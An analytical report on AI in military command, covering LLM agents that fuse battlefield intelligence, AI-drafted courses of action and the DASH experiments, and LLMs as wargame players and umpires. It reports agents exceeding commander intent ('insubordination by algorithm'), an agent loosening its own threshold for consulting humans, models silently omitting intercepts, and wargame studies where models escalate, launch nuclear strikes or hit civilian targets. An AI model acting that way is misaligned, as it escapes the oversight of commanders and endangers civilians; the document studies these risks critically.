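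The appeal of an agent over a fixed pipeline is clearest when the commander's needs change. Davidovic imagines a commander saying in the middle of an operation that a hostage may be in one of several trucks. A fixed pipeline would need new code, but an agent could search all the cameras for the hostage's blue clothes even though no engineer had planned for hostages.

The agent has the same freedom in applying the rules meant to restrain it. Davidovic describes an agent that remembers how tree shade once altered a vehicle's colour, and therefore accepts a lower level of confidence than it otherwise would before proceeding. She argues that even when engineers have written an explicit rule about when to consult a human, the LLM has to interpret it. INSS's *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, from the US National Defense University, uses the term "insubordination by algorithm" for unanticipated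 behaviour that exceeds the commander's intent. The problem depends partly on design, because engineers can enforce some limits in ordinary code outside the LLM, as Davidovic recommends.

Davidovic acknowledges that it is uncertain how far armies have gone with such agents, and she finds no public evidence that Lattice has an LLM agent at its centre. Her paper, a preprint written in April 2026, has not been peer reviewed. More information has come out since then. The Transportation Command official described using a Palantir product that orchestrates agents inside Maven, though for logistics. The Pentagon's Agent Network is closer to her subject, but the department has not published how its agents weigh conflicting reports.

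### Four vehicles and a fuel request

In Davidovic's main example of conflicting evidence, a drone shows four vehicles, a patrol describes "a small convoy", and an intercepted message requests fuel for a number of trucks that doesn't match the drone's count. To see what difference this makes, suppose the request is for enough fuel for ten trucks.

By her account, an older system would probably display the output of the sensor with the highest confidence, perhaps with a count of how many others agree. Here it would show the drone's count of four, which is consistent with "a small convoy". If the intercept carries no location, the matching test can't connect it to these trucks. The commander would see four vehicles and two sources in agreement.

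An agent could treat the mismatch as information. Suppose that before the intercept, there was a 20 percent chance that six more trucks were hidden nearby. A unit with ten trucks would send such a message 80 percent of the time, and a unit with four would do so 20 percent of the time, to stock up. The chance of hidden trucks then rises to (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2), or 50 percent. If small units in this army habitually ask for too much, so that a unit with four trucks would also send the message 80 percent of the time, the chance stays at 20 percent.

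So the answer depends on the enemy's fuel-ordering habits. An LLM may never do this calculation, but whatever it writes about the missing trucks implies some assumption about those habits, and the user won't know which one. An intelligence officer who has followed the unit for months might know them. The agent might also send the drone back to look again. If the drone had an even chance of spotting hidden trucks and found none, the 50 percent probability would fall to about 33 percent.

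The screen might finally read "four vehicles" or "four, possibly ten". Only the second gives the commander a reason to ask questions. The agent has still done better than the fixed pipeline, which lost the discrepancy altogether. But an engineer can find and correct the rule that made the pipeline drop the intercept, whereas an agent with a different memory might handle the next intercept differently. Showing the three reports beside the conclusion would solve the problem here, but would not work with three thousand reports.

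### The prosecutor's file

Davidovic concludes that a commander's final approval does not restore human judgment once an AI agent has chosen the evidence. In her own summary of the paper, the human is "reasoning over a reality the machine already constructed". A force often strikes one target and spares another mainly because of what the data showed. If an agent decided what to look for and how to interpret it, human judgment played little part in that reason. Her minimum standard for control, that human judgment must be a key part of the explanation, is therefore not met, even though a human approved the strike.

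She compares the commander to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling the accused was near the scene and that the accused owns the same type of gun the killer used, but leaves out a video that gives the accused an alibi. The prosecutor files the charge in good faith, and months later everyone learns that the accused was innocent. People trying to explain the mistake would look first at what the officer put in the file, because the prosecutor's writing and submitting the charge explains very little.

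This explains well what went wrong in that case, but it doesn't show that prosecutors who depend on police files can't exercise judgment. A prosecutor can ask for the rest of the file and question the officer, and defence lawyers look for what the officer omitted. A commander without equivalent checks is in the same position as the prosecutor in that case. Davidovic also writes that displacing a human in this way is the same thing as making their judgment insignificant. This comes close to settling the question by definition, since an agent can displace part of a judgment and leave the rest. The commander at the river, for example, still chose the bridge for a reason of her own, regardless of who had counted the enemy.

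Some critics would look for human judgment earlier, in the design and testing of the agent. Davidovic accepts that humans need not decide at every step, but she thinks their decisions become too distant from the result when an agent sets its own sub-goals and its memory keeps changing, so that neither the developer's intent nor the commander's can explain a particular result. Her reply is convincing for an agent that runs for weeks, but weaker for one that starts each task with an empty memory and a fixed list of sources, because testers can test something close to what the staff will use.

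The other alternative she considers is live supervision. She grants that real oversight would satisfy at least some of the people who insist on human judgment, but she doubts that anyone could supervise so much processing without another AI system in between. The 25,000 readers suggest she is right about complete supervision, but supervisors could still take samples. If they read 300 randomly chosen reports that an agent had discarded and none mattered, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of all the discarded reports did. If the agent had discarded a million reports, nearly 10,000 of them could still matter. Sampling can expose a bad filter, but it probably won't find a particular missing report, such as one from tonight's patrol.

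In a footnote, Davidovic adds that supervisors would be judging whether the agents perform as expected, which is different from judging the enemy. This is only partly true of sampling, because anyone deciding whether a discarded patrol report mattered also has to think about the enemy.

### Staffs have always filtered

Davidovic says less about a problem raised by her own comparison, in which a human police officer selects the file. Large staffs were selecting information for commanders long before AI models existed. If selection by someone else removes judgment from a decision, those commanders were already deciding without judgment.

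In *Fighting with Data*, written for the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) describes how staffs correlated reports without AI. Each section reviewed its own sensor data, often without seeing the others', and the sections reconciled their results through conversation and repeated briefings. The work was slow, and people missed or misread anomalies. Pfaff admits that this account is a deliberate straw man. He also cites a 2024 report that the fire support element of an American corps did with 20 people what had taken many more in the Iraq War. Some officers consider selecting information a benefit in itself. *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* argues that beyond a certain point more information makes decisions worse, and asks whether commanders would do better with a curated set.

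One difference between an intelligence officer and an AI agent is that a commander can ask the officer what he left out and why, and the officer has a legal duty of his own if his work leads to an attack. Another is how errors combine. Suppose three staff sections each see the same report and each has a 20 percent chance of overlooking its importance. If they err independently, all three overlook it 0.8 percent of the time. A single agent that overlooks 5 percent of such reports misses fewer than any one section, but a headquarters that relies on it misses about six times as many as the three sections together. If the old divisions between sections meant that only one of them saw the report, the agent instead cuts the misses from 20 percent to 5. Neither Pfaff nor Davidovic has data on which case is more typical.

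Pfaff is more hopeful than Davidovic about the role left for people. He borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries. A puzzle, such as identifying a truck, has a right answer that more data can help find. A mystery, such as why the truck is there, involves intent or deception and may never have a clear answer. In his account, machines take over much of the sorting and correlation, while the staff spends more time testing interpretations of the picture and deciding how much risk to accept.

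The fuel request shows how hard it is to keep those jobs apart. Counting the trucks was a puzzle, but during that step the agent also had to consider why someone wanted so much fuel, which was a mystery. A staff that tests only the finished picture may never learn that the counting step came to include this question. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, expects making sense of a situation to become "increasingly machine-mediated", and argues that humans should have influence throughout the formation of a decision instead of at a single point.

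Commanders have long exercised judgment on evidence that other people selected, so Davidovic's claim is too broad if it means that they can't. A narrower version holds, in which a commander's approval is nominal on any point where nobody in the headquarters can find out what the system left out, or why.

### The supplier's part in the picture

With commercial software, some of the people who shaped the selection work for a company. *Epistemic Delegation* (2026), a Small Wars Journal essay by Yilma Makonnen, a master's student at Georgetown University, defines the term as states' reliance on private systems to produce, organise and interpret the knowledge behind military decisions. Makonnen's main example is Palantir's work in Ukraine. He describes four ways in which companies influence what commanders know, but does not claim that companies replace commanders.

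The first two are filtering and salience, or what stands out. These choices can be ordinary. In Lattice, Anduril set the 30-day limit on most records and the list of icons, and the programmer who connects a sensor chooses the expiry time within that limit. A default can influence a commander facing a river even if nobody at the company considered her situation. So can a ranking that puts radars above bridging equipment because an earlier customer cared most about aircraft.

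Makonnen uses "opacity" to mean that a system can show its users more of the battlefield while outsiders learn less about how it produced the view. An inspector may learn that the software identified a target but not how it weighted the sources. He acknowledges that such systems may also keep better records than a human staff, which would make investigations easier. Such records could contain, for example, fields like Lattice's for the origin of data and matches.

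Wei and Shu (2026) point out in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* that a model's supplier can build in limits on its use, change its behaviour with a new version, or withdraw it, as the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed. If a model openly refuses to summarise a set of intercepts, an officer can read them herself, but if it omits them without notice, she sees only a shorter summary. A new version might also interpret "a small convoy" differently from the old one, so the picture of the battlefield could change overnight even though the enemy had not moved.

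Both works are conceptual, and Wei and Shu also advocate their own system design. Neither measures how often a supplier's choice has altered a military decision. To do that, someone would have to run the same raw reports through two companies' systems and compare what each displayed.

Dependence, the last of Makonnen's mechanisms, makes that comparison harder to arrange. Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported in September that Maven had more than 100,000 users, about twice the official figure from May. Terrill reports that the Marine Corps has moved its situation reports from a manual process to a Maven application. Marines therefore now write some of the evidence in the same system that fuses it. The government owns Maven, which gives it more control than an ordinary customer has, but Palantir develops it. In Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s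 everything app*, the department's AI chief says that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" military systems for analysing data. Replacing them probably removed some of the barriers between staff sections that Pfaff describes, but it also left staff officers who doubt what Maven shows with fewer other systems to check.

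## How AI generates courses of action

A tool that drafts courses of action works from the fused picture of the battlefield, so errors in that picture carry over into its options. A model takes the mission, forces, terrain and constraints and drafts several options. A simulator or a set of rules may then score them, and the staff receives a list, often with the supposedly best option at the top. People have made choices at every step of this process, but few of those choices are visible in the list.

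### COA-GPT

In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) of the US Army Research Laboratory describe an early design step by step. They connected OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to a military scenario in StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. In the scenario, a task force of 16 units has to cross a river, destroy an enemy force of 17 units and seize an objective on the far side.

The model receives all of this as a prompt. A few sentences describe the terrain, a river running north to south with four named bridges, and give their coordinates. Each unit, including every enemy unit, is a line of data with a type and a position. The model therefore has the enemy's exact location when it plans, which real staffs rarely have. The prompt also contains a few lines of doctrine listing forms of manoeuvre and types of attack and defence.

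The main constraint is the set of available commands. The model gives each friendly unit one command, either to move to a point and fight whatever it meets on the way, or to engage a particular enemy unit. It can't order a unit to wait until another has crossed, or to feint and then pull back, even if that would be the best plan.

For each plan, the model writes a name, a short description and the commands. The template requires the description to explain why the plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and different from the others. The user therefore reads an argument for the plan before any other program has tested whether it is feasible. The user picks a plan and comments on it, and the model revises it. The program simulates the plan and reports the results only after the user approves the final version. The exchange takes a few minutes.

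The score adds 10 points for each unit that advances over a bridge and for each enemy unit destroyed, and subtracts 10 for each unit that retreats over a bridge and for each friendly unit lost. A plan that gets 12 units across, destroys 12 enemy units and loses 8 of its own scores 160, and so does a plan that gets 8 across, destroys 8 and loses none. A ranking based on this score would treat the two plans as equal, though a commander might care a great deal about the eight lost units.

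Goecks and Waytowich had the model write five plans for each version of COA-GPT and simulated each plan ten times. Even without human comments, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier AI systems, one of which had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. The best version, after human comments, scored 3.4 percent below a human expert. However, COA-GPT lost more units than the other methods, and the expert lost the fewest. The researchers suggest COA-GPT may have lost more because it gave each unit a single command at the start, while the expert and the other systems could give new commands throughout.

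The test was small and easy. The game is mostly deterministic, so fifty simulations of five plans provide little more evidence than one run of each would. The enemy moved to fixed positions at the main crossings and fired at whatever came into range. The human comments were the same for every plan and contained tactical advice, such as sending both aviation units against the enemy's aviation, so some of the improvement is due to the person who wrote them. The expert was playing the game live instead of writing a plan, so the 3.4 percent gap doesn't compare a model's plan with a staff's.

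### Later designs

A single model can write a plan that reads well but can't work. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists conflicting actions, broken resource limits and physically impossible manoeuvres as typical faults. Its system, developed at Zhengzhou University in China, divides planning among several agents. One explores routes, another assesses the situation, and a third coordinates the units' actions. A validator then checks the draft against hard limits such as weapon range and ammunition. Finally, a simulated opponent tests the plan by predicting where the most important units will go and reacting to them.

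In simulations, this system improved mission success by 19.4 percent and cut operational cost by 41.7 percent compared with an LLM that wrote the plan in one step. Both figures compare two programs, so they aren't evidence about human staffs. A validator of this kind would detect a plan that uses more ammunition than a unit has, but not an incorrect enemy count, because it checks the plan against the same data used to write it.

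Less public data is available on tools that real headquarters use. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for an e-book, promises a 36 percent cut in planning time and cites results from Thunderforge, a Pentagon project at the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. This is a supplier's claim about speed, which a staff can also gain by checking less.

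### The DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force compared AI tools with its own personnel in three experiments in Las Vegas, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each one, company programmers worked with air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, to build a tool for one kind of decision. These decisions take minutes and are much smaller than a division's plan for a river crossing. One line of an operation order might cover several of them.

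The first round, in April, involved four companies, an Air Force coding team, and American and Canadian battle managers. The tools recommended how to respond to something on the battlefield, such as by attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official Air Force account, reports that decision time fell sevenfold and the software generated three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". But the battle managers worked unaided first and then used the tools in similar scenarios, so some of the speed gain may have come from practice.

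Six companies and an Air Force team took part in DASH 2 in July, using tools that chose the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, based partly on watching the event, describes software that gave operators a ranked list, often with reasons. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Henley also states that the software's accuracy was on par with human performance.

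Major General Robert Claude (no connection with the AI model Claude), who was involved in the project, gave reporters a less flattering account. He said that human staff produced three options in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, but that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable" (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). The errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor recommended for use in cloudy weather.

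Both accounts could be true, because "on par" describes a rate, and at the same error rate a tool that generates more options also produces more bad ones. Neither account gives the human error rate, but suppose people and software each get 20 percent of their options wrong. A staff that writes three options for each of 20 problems would produce 12 bad ones, while a tool that generates 6,000 would produce 1,200. The Air Force reported that a single change to one vendor's algorithm would have raised the validity of its recommendations from about 70 percent to more than 90 percent. At 70 percent, 6,000 options would include 1,800 bad ones, and at 90 percent they would include 600.

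The speed figures are just as hard to compare. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. Claude's figures imply that they produced a set of options 120 times faster. Breaking Defense adjusted for the number of options and got a factor of 400. These ratios measure only how fast options appear, not how long a careful person would need to find the infrared weapon among them.

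### What 97 percent measured

DASH 3, in September 2025, again had six teams from companies and one from the Air Force, with operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The tools generated fuller courses of action than before, for problems that included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled Navy ship. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The AI systems could generate options in under a minute, and the best system reached 97 percent.

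Neither the official account nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* defines "viable and tactically valid". Ohlund said the tools considered risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces, so a viable option was probably one without a serious mistake on those points. Such an option might not be the best one, and it might not succeed against an enemy who reacted to it. The accounts also omit how many options the evaluators scored, how many people took part, the other six systems' scores, and whether the evaluators knew which options came from software.

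The missing scores matter because 97 percent is the score of the best of seven systems. If all seven had a true rate of 90 percent and evaluators scored 30 options from each, there would be a 76 percent chance that at least one system got 29 or more right (97 percent) by luck. Luck would explain very little if the evaluators scored thousands of options.

Ohlund gave Breaking Defense several other caveats. The organisers deliberately put the operators under stress and outside their normal training. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of documents shortly beforehand, and the people forgot or misremembered some of what they had read. The company that scored 97 percent had also normalised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form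 its software could use. In a real headquarters, someone would have to repeat that work whenever the data changed.

The simulation did not fully model weather either, so people added its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. DASH 3 is therefore weak evidence that developers have fixed the kind of mistake Claude described. Still, the best tool beat people who were rushed and working outside their speciality, as undermanned staffs often are. Ohlund considered none of the six companies' tools ready for operational use.

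The Air Force has since linked these tools. In May 2026 it ran an experiment called MASH, which Henley (2026) describes in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. One tool recommended actions against a target, another ranked weapons for each action, and a third added the support that each pairing needed. Each simulation combined tools from three teams, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. Errors can build up along such a chain, as they do in data fusion. A captain who took part said that his team could now complete five or six taskings in the time that one used to take. Neither account gives an accuracy figure, and Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* doesn't give one either for a further DASH round, which included real-time changes to the rules of engagement.

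### A hundred hours of reading

The software in DASH 2 produced 6,000 options for 20 problems in one hour. Reading them all at one minute each would take 100 hours. A battle manager who spent that whole hour reading would get through 60 of them, or 1 percent. That is three options per problem, the same number that Claude said human staff produced.

A minute is also too short to find a subtle error. Someone who needs five minutes per option to check the weapon, the sensor and the weather can check 12 options in the hour, fewer than one per problem. Adding readers doesn't help much either, since reading everything at the original speed would take 100 people.

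So software also has to choose which options people see. Ohlund wants computers to consider every possible combination and present commanders with the "highest quality menu of decisions". Whoever defines quality for that ranking has a large influence on the decision. If the definition gives a lost friendly unit the same weight as a destroyed enemy unit, as COA-GPT's score did, an attack with heavy friendly losses can take one of the three places on the menu, while a cautious plan can rank 40th and not be shown.

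### How a list steers the choice

A list of options affects a commander's decision most through what it leaves out. In the earlier river example, an agent offered the commander three plans. If it had generated 300 and discarded 297, she could not have told whether one of the discarded plans used a ford ten kilometres to the south. Generating many drafts doesn't guarantee variety, because all 300 could use the same crossing and differ only in start time. The published DASH figures give the number of options but not how many were substantially different. COA-GPT's prompt calls for plans that differ significantly, but the model itself assesses whether they do.

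Order affects how much attention each remaining option gets. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), a US Army vision of future headquarters, includes a short story in which planning software offers a Major Mahomes three alternatives during an attack, ranked by expected success. The top two score much higher, so he studies only those. The story isn't evidence of how real officers behave, but it shows that researchers who favour these tools treat it as normal for an officer not to examine the third option. This is reasonable if the scores are good, but if the software has misjudged the third plan, the officer is unlikely to find out.

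The same story contains an example of misleading wording. When Mahomes asks how the two leading plans differ, the software describes the first as "more conservative", but adds that it would achieve only part of the mission and has a slightly higher expected casualty rate. A tired officer who remembered only "conservative" could easily choose it to protect his soldiers. Descriptions can also make bad plans look better than they are, because a model that has to explain why every plan is feasible will write a fluent case for the bad ones too. DefenseScoop reports that in DASH 2, the reasons attached to rankings gave battle managers more confidence. That helps only if the reasons are more convincing for good options than for bad ones.

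Estimated chances of success can mislead in the same way. Suppose a screen shows a 72 percent chance of success for the bridge and 68 percent for the upstream crossing, based on 50 simulations of each. The standard error of that four-point difference is about nine points, so another set of simulations might easily reverse the order. Running 5,000 simulations of each plan would reduce the error to about one point and make the ranking stable, but the ranking could still be wrong if the simulator modeled the enemy incorrectly.

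A wrong estimate of the enemy affects every plan on the list. Suppose a commander's three plans each have an 80 percent chance of success against one enemy company and a 20 percent chance against a battalion. If there is a 30 percent chance that she faces a battalion, each plan's chance of success is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20, or 62 percent. A tool that assumes a single company will show 80 percent for all three. Switching plans doesn't help her, because the battalion would probably defeat the other plans too. She would do better with a list that included one plan built on a different estimate of the enemy, even if that plan ranked last.

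### The staff's favourite plan

Defenders of these tools can reply that human staffs also steer commanders. A staff short of time may work hard on one favourite plan and add two weak alternatives to make up the expected three, leaving the commander with only one realistic option. She does not see the plans that the staff dismissed in conversation, and the briefing officer chooses the order and wording in which the options are presented. A machine that searches thousands of combinations might give her a wider range of plans to consider than such a staff would.

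Accounts from the DASH experiments suggest that AI tools can help people consider more options, though the outputs are imperfect. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a participant, told DefenseScoop that he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft when he needs to investigate something, although a satellite might work without endangering a crew. He valued software that suggested options he wouldn't have thought of. Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force researcher who worked on the experiments, said in Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* that the tools were "not perfect" but let people consider more options faster. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, another participant, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and used them as a starting point.

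But Mucheberger also said that he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' systems, so he was least able to check the suggestions that widened his range of options the most. A battle manager who has spent years with reconnaissance aircraft will notice if the software sends one to the wrong place, but might not notice that a satellite won't pass overhead for another six hours. Human staffs can partly solve this by asking a space officer. A headquarters that uses software to widen its options would need to keep enough specialists to judge them, which limits how many planners it can cut.

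The case for AI-generated courses of action is strongest when they add to the staff's work. If planners sketch their own options before opening the tool, the commander can see what each set missed and compare the staff's favourite plan with alternatives that nobody made weak on purpose. If the tool goes first, the staff may just refine its top three options. The commander then gets the plan the program ranked highest instead of the staff's favourite, and may find it harder to learn why it was chosen.

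## Language models as players and umpires in wargames

When a staff wargames its candidate plans, someone plays the enemy, someone rules on the effects of each move, and someone records the lessons. An LLM can do any of these jobs. The commander usually sees only the written result, so whoever does these jobs strongly influences what she believes about a plan before she chooses one.

### One turn of a game

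*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which eight fictional countries, named after colours, interact over 14 turns, each representing one day.

The researchers first set the scenario. Either nothing has happened yet, one country has invaded another, or one country has launched a cyberattack. They also give each country written goals, a history, fixed facts such as its form of government, and numbers that can change, such as its GDP and military capacity.

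An LLM then plays each country. Suppose Red has invaded Blue, and Green has to respond. The LLM playing Green receives the profiles of all eight countries, the history of earlier days and the latest changes in the numbers. It writes up to 250 words of private reasoning, then picks up to three actions from a menu that runs from trade agreements to a nuclear strike. It can also send messages. Green might build up its forces and warn Red to withdraw. The other seven countries move at the same time.

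Adjudication has two parts. Fixed rules update numbers such as military capacity, so the same action always has the same effect on them. A separate LLM, called the world model, then writes an account of what the day's actions caused. If it writes that Green's warning has brought Green and Blue closer together, every player reads that as fact the next morning. The second day starts from this account and the new numbers. The program records the moves and the reasoning, and the researchers later score the actions for escalation and draw their conclusions.

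In a staff wargame of a river crossing, an LLM could play the defenders, act as umpire or summarise the record. If it plays the defenders and pulls them back as soon as the artillery opens fire, the staff comes away believing that this enemy withdraws under fire. If it is the umpire and rules that the bombardment kept enemy reserves away from the bridge, the staff comes away believing that artillery has this effect. If it summarises the record, it may report that the plan succeeded in most runs but omit that every success depended on that one ruling. The commander would then not know that the conclusion about the plan rests on a guess about artillery.

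### The first experiments

The US military tried to replace human players with computer models long before LLMs existed. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), citing a 2021 study by Emery, reports that this made play more "rational" but also led to more use of nuclear weapons. Emery suggested, as Rivera and colleagues also report, that the computer models took too little account of non-material harms. People in a realistic game, by contrast, feel the weight of their decisions.

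This was a hypothesis, but it makes sense for a program that counts only territory and losses, because it can't account for consequences its designers left out. LLMs are trained on text that includes a lot of moral argument, so the old result doesn't necessarily apply to them.

Rivera and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. All five showed some escalation, and most escalated even in the scenario with no initial event. The escalation was often sudden and hard to predict. The simulated countries tended to build up arms against each other, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. However, a single model played all eight countries in each simulation, so the arms races show how a model reacts to copies of itself.

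Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 people from military, government, intelligence or academic backgrounds, who played a wargame in 48 teams. Each team advised the US president during a fictional crisis in the Taiwan Strait and chose among 21 actions over two moves. First, the team recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. Then the weapon misfired, causing casualties among Chinese maritime militia, and the team had to plan a response. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o separately played the same game 80 times in each configuration, each simulating a whole team and its discussion.

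For 16 of the 21 actions, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the humans chose them. By this measure, GPT-4 matched the humans on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9. Although GPT-3.5 matched the humans on the most actions, it was more likely than the other two models to fire on Chinese vessels and to let the AI weapon operate fully automatically. The number of matches is a limited guide to how well a model can substitute for human players, because it counts a difference over opening fire the same as any other difference.

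All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, so they weren't simply more aggressive. But they could respond oddly to instructions. When the researchers added the president's priorities, which put American lives first and avoiding escalation third, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often.

The simulated discussions were poor, with team members agreeing in what Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results. This is a serious fault in a simulated enemy, because a staff that tested its plan against a cautious general and then a reckless one might see the same behavior both times.

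### What newer models do

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted Rivera's design to measure how often models attack targets that the law of war protects. Six countries played for 14 turns and took up to three actions per turn. The 30 available actions included strikes on military bases, on railways and power stations that soldiers and civilians both use, and on purely civilian places such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran 30 simulations each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1.

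Llama chose an average of 3.47 strikes on purely civilian targets per simulation, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini 0.90. Only the gap between Llama and Gemini was statistically reliable. Even Llama's figure is below 2 percent of the 252 actions the six countries could take in a simulation, but strikes on military targets were always on the same menu. Expected civilian casualties per strike on a civilian or shared target rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. Drinkall based the casualty values on three historical cases for each type of target, so they allow only rough comparisons.

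In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers, in 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from about 30 options, which ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced an intention, which could differ from what they did. Occasionally the program replaced a choice with a more escalatory one to simulate an accident, and notified only the side that had made the choice.

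At least one side used nuclear signals, such as alerts, in every game. Claude crossed the threshold that Payne labels tactical nuclear use in 12 of its 14 appearances (86 percent), Gemini in 11 of 14 (79 percent) and GPT-5.2 in 9 of 14 (64 percent), counting both sides when a model played itself. These figures may overstate actual use, because a side that went straight to threatening a strategic strike would also count as having crossed the tactical threshold. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule twice escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to that level.

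No model ever chose any of the eight options ranging from a minimal concession to complete surrender. A losing side at most reduced its violence. Nuclear moves made the opponent de-escalate only a quarter of the time. A staff that took these games as evidence about real governments would conclude that enemies never give way and that nuclear threats rarely work.

Deadlines made a large difference to GPT-5.2, which crossed the tactical threshold in one of six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from that of other differences between the scenarios. Still, testing GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have made it look passive.

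Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, reduced the game to one decision. A model advises a country with nuclear weapons in the last round of a contest against a country that has none. Launching guarantees victory without retaliation. The prompt includes the leaders' expectation that they will win but does not mention civilians. Touchent ran each version 30 times on each of nine models. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 percent of runs in every version. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason in English to the English prompt raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 percent. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37 percent.

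These runs are also consistent with Emery's hypothesis about the early computer players. In the 30 ordinary English runs in which Sonnet's side was winning, it launched in one of the 13 where its reasoning contained moral vocabulary and in 11 of the other 17. However, Touchent drew up the list of moral words after reading the answers, and can't tell whether the moral reasoning caused the restraint.

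A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), gave milder results. The researchers, who work at CSIS and at Scale AI, which supplies planning tools to the Pentagon, put 151 scenarios to eight models, varied the country that the model advised, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. The models recommended threatening to use them far more often, at rates of 8 to 22 percent depending on the model.

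All three 2026 studies used GPT-5.2. It nearly always launched in Touchent's game and hardly ever recommended nuclear use in Jensen's, while its behavior in Payne's varied with the deadline. The differences probably come from the games and the settings, since the model was nominally the same. A game's design may therefore determine how aggressive an enemy played by GPT-5.2 is, and a designer could make it aggressive without intending to.

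Repeating a question can change the answer too. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times and got the same answer every time for only 43 percent of the crisis questions. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and neither in others. Models also recommended nuclear threats or use more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 percent), which may partly reflect real differences in doctrine.

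The newest players are the eight models in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which include GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. They played a game about the sovereignty of Greenland, and all eight escalated more when the prompt primed them for coercion.

A model's play is still hard to predict and changes with the details of the prompt, which is the early finding that has held up best. Models also still escalate in games that reward escalation or impose a deadline, but they do so much less in Jensen's questions. None of these newer studies repeated Lamparth's comparison with human experts, so it is unknown whether current models are more aggressive than people in the same game. Newer models may be better at playing an assigned character. Payne's briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, and Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy in 29 percent of its turns, Claude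 in 14 percent and GPT-5.2 in none. Given these differences, the choice of model would still have a large effect on the enemy's character.

### Who rules on the moves

Wargamers have disagreed about umpires for two centuries. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) recounts that in the 1820s the early Kriegsspiel settled moves with tables and dice. By the 1870s many umpires had switched to their own judgment because the rules were too slow. Fixed rules are consistent and anyone can inspect them, but they can't handle a move that their designers didn't foresee. A human umpire can rule on anything, but players have to trust the umpire's experience and accept that another umpire might have ruled differently. Many games combine the two by letting an umpire adjust the results the rules produce.

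Stephen Downes-Martin, a wargaming specialist whom Epstein cites, calls umpires the "dominant players" rather than impartial controllers, because their rulings determine the reality everyone else plays in.

An LLM umpire can judge moves inexpensively without fixed rules, but research on LLMs as judges of text has found that they can favour an answer because it is longer or because of its place in the order. They also tend to rate their own text more highly. In a wargame, such an umpire might favour a plan because the same model drafted it or because the argument for it is long.

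Epstein tested how much the umpire's method matters, using 378 player actions from nine games of an exercise about a real incident in July 2026, when AI agents broke into the servers of the software company Hugging Face. Each action came with the player's claimed odds of success and arguments for and against. The umpire turned these into a target number for a 20-sided die, and the roll decided whether the action succeeded. Epstein then changed only the umpire, keeping the actions and die rolls the same.

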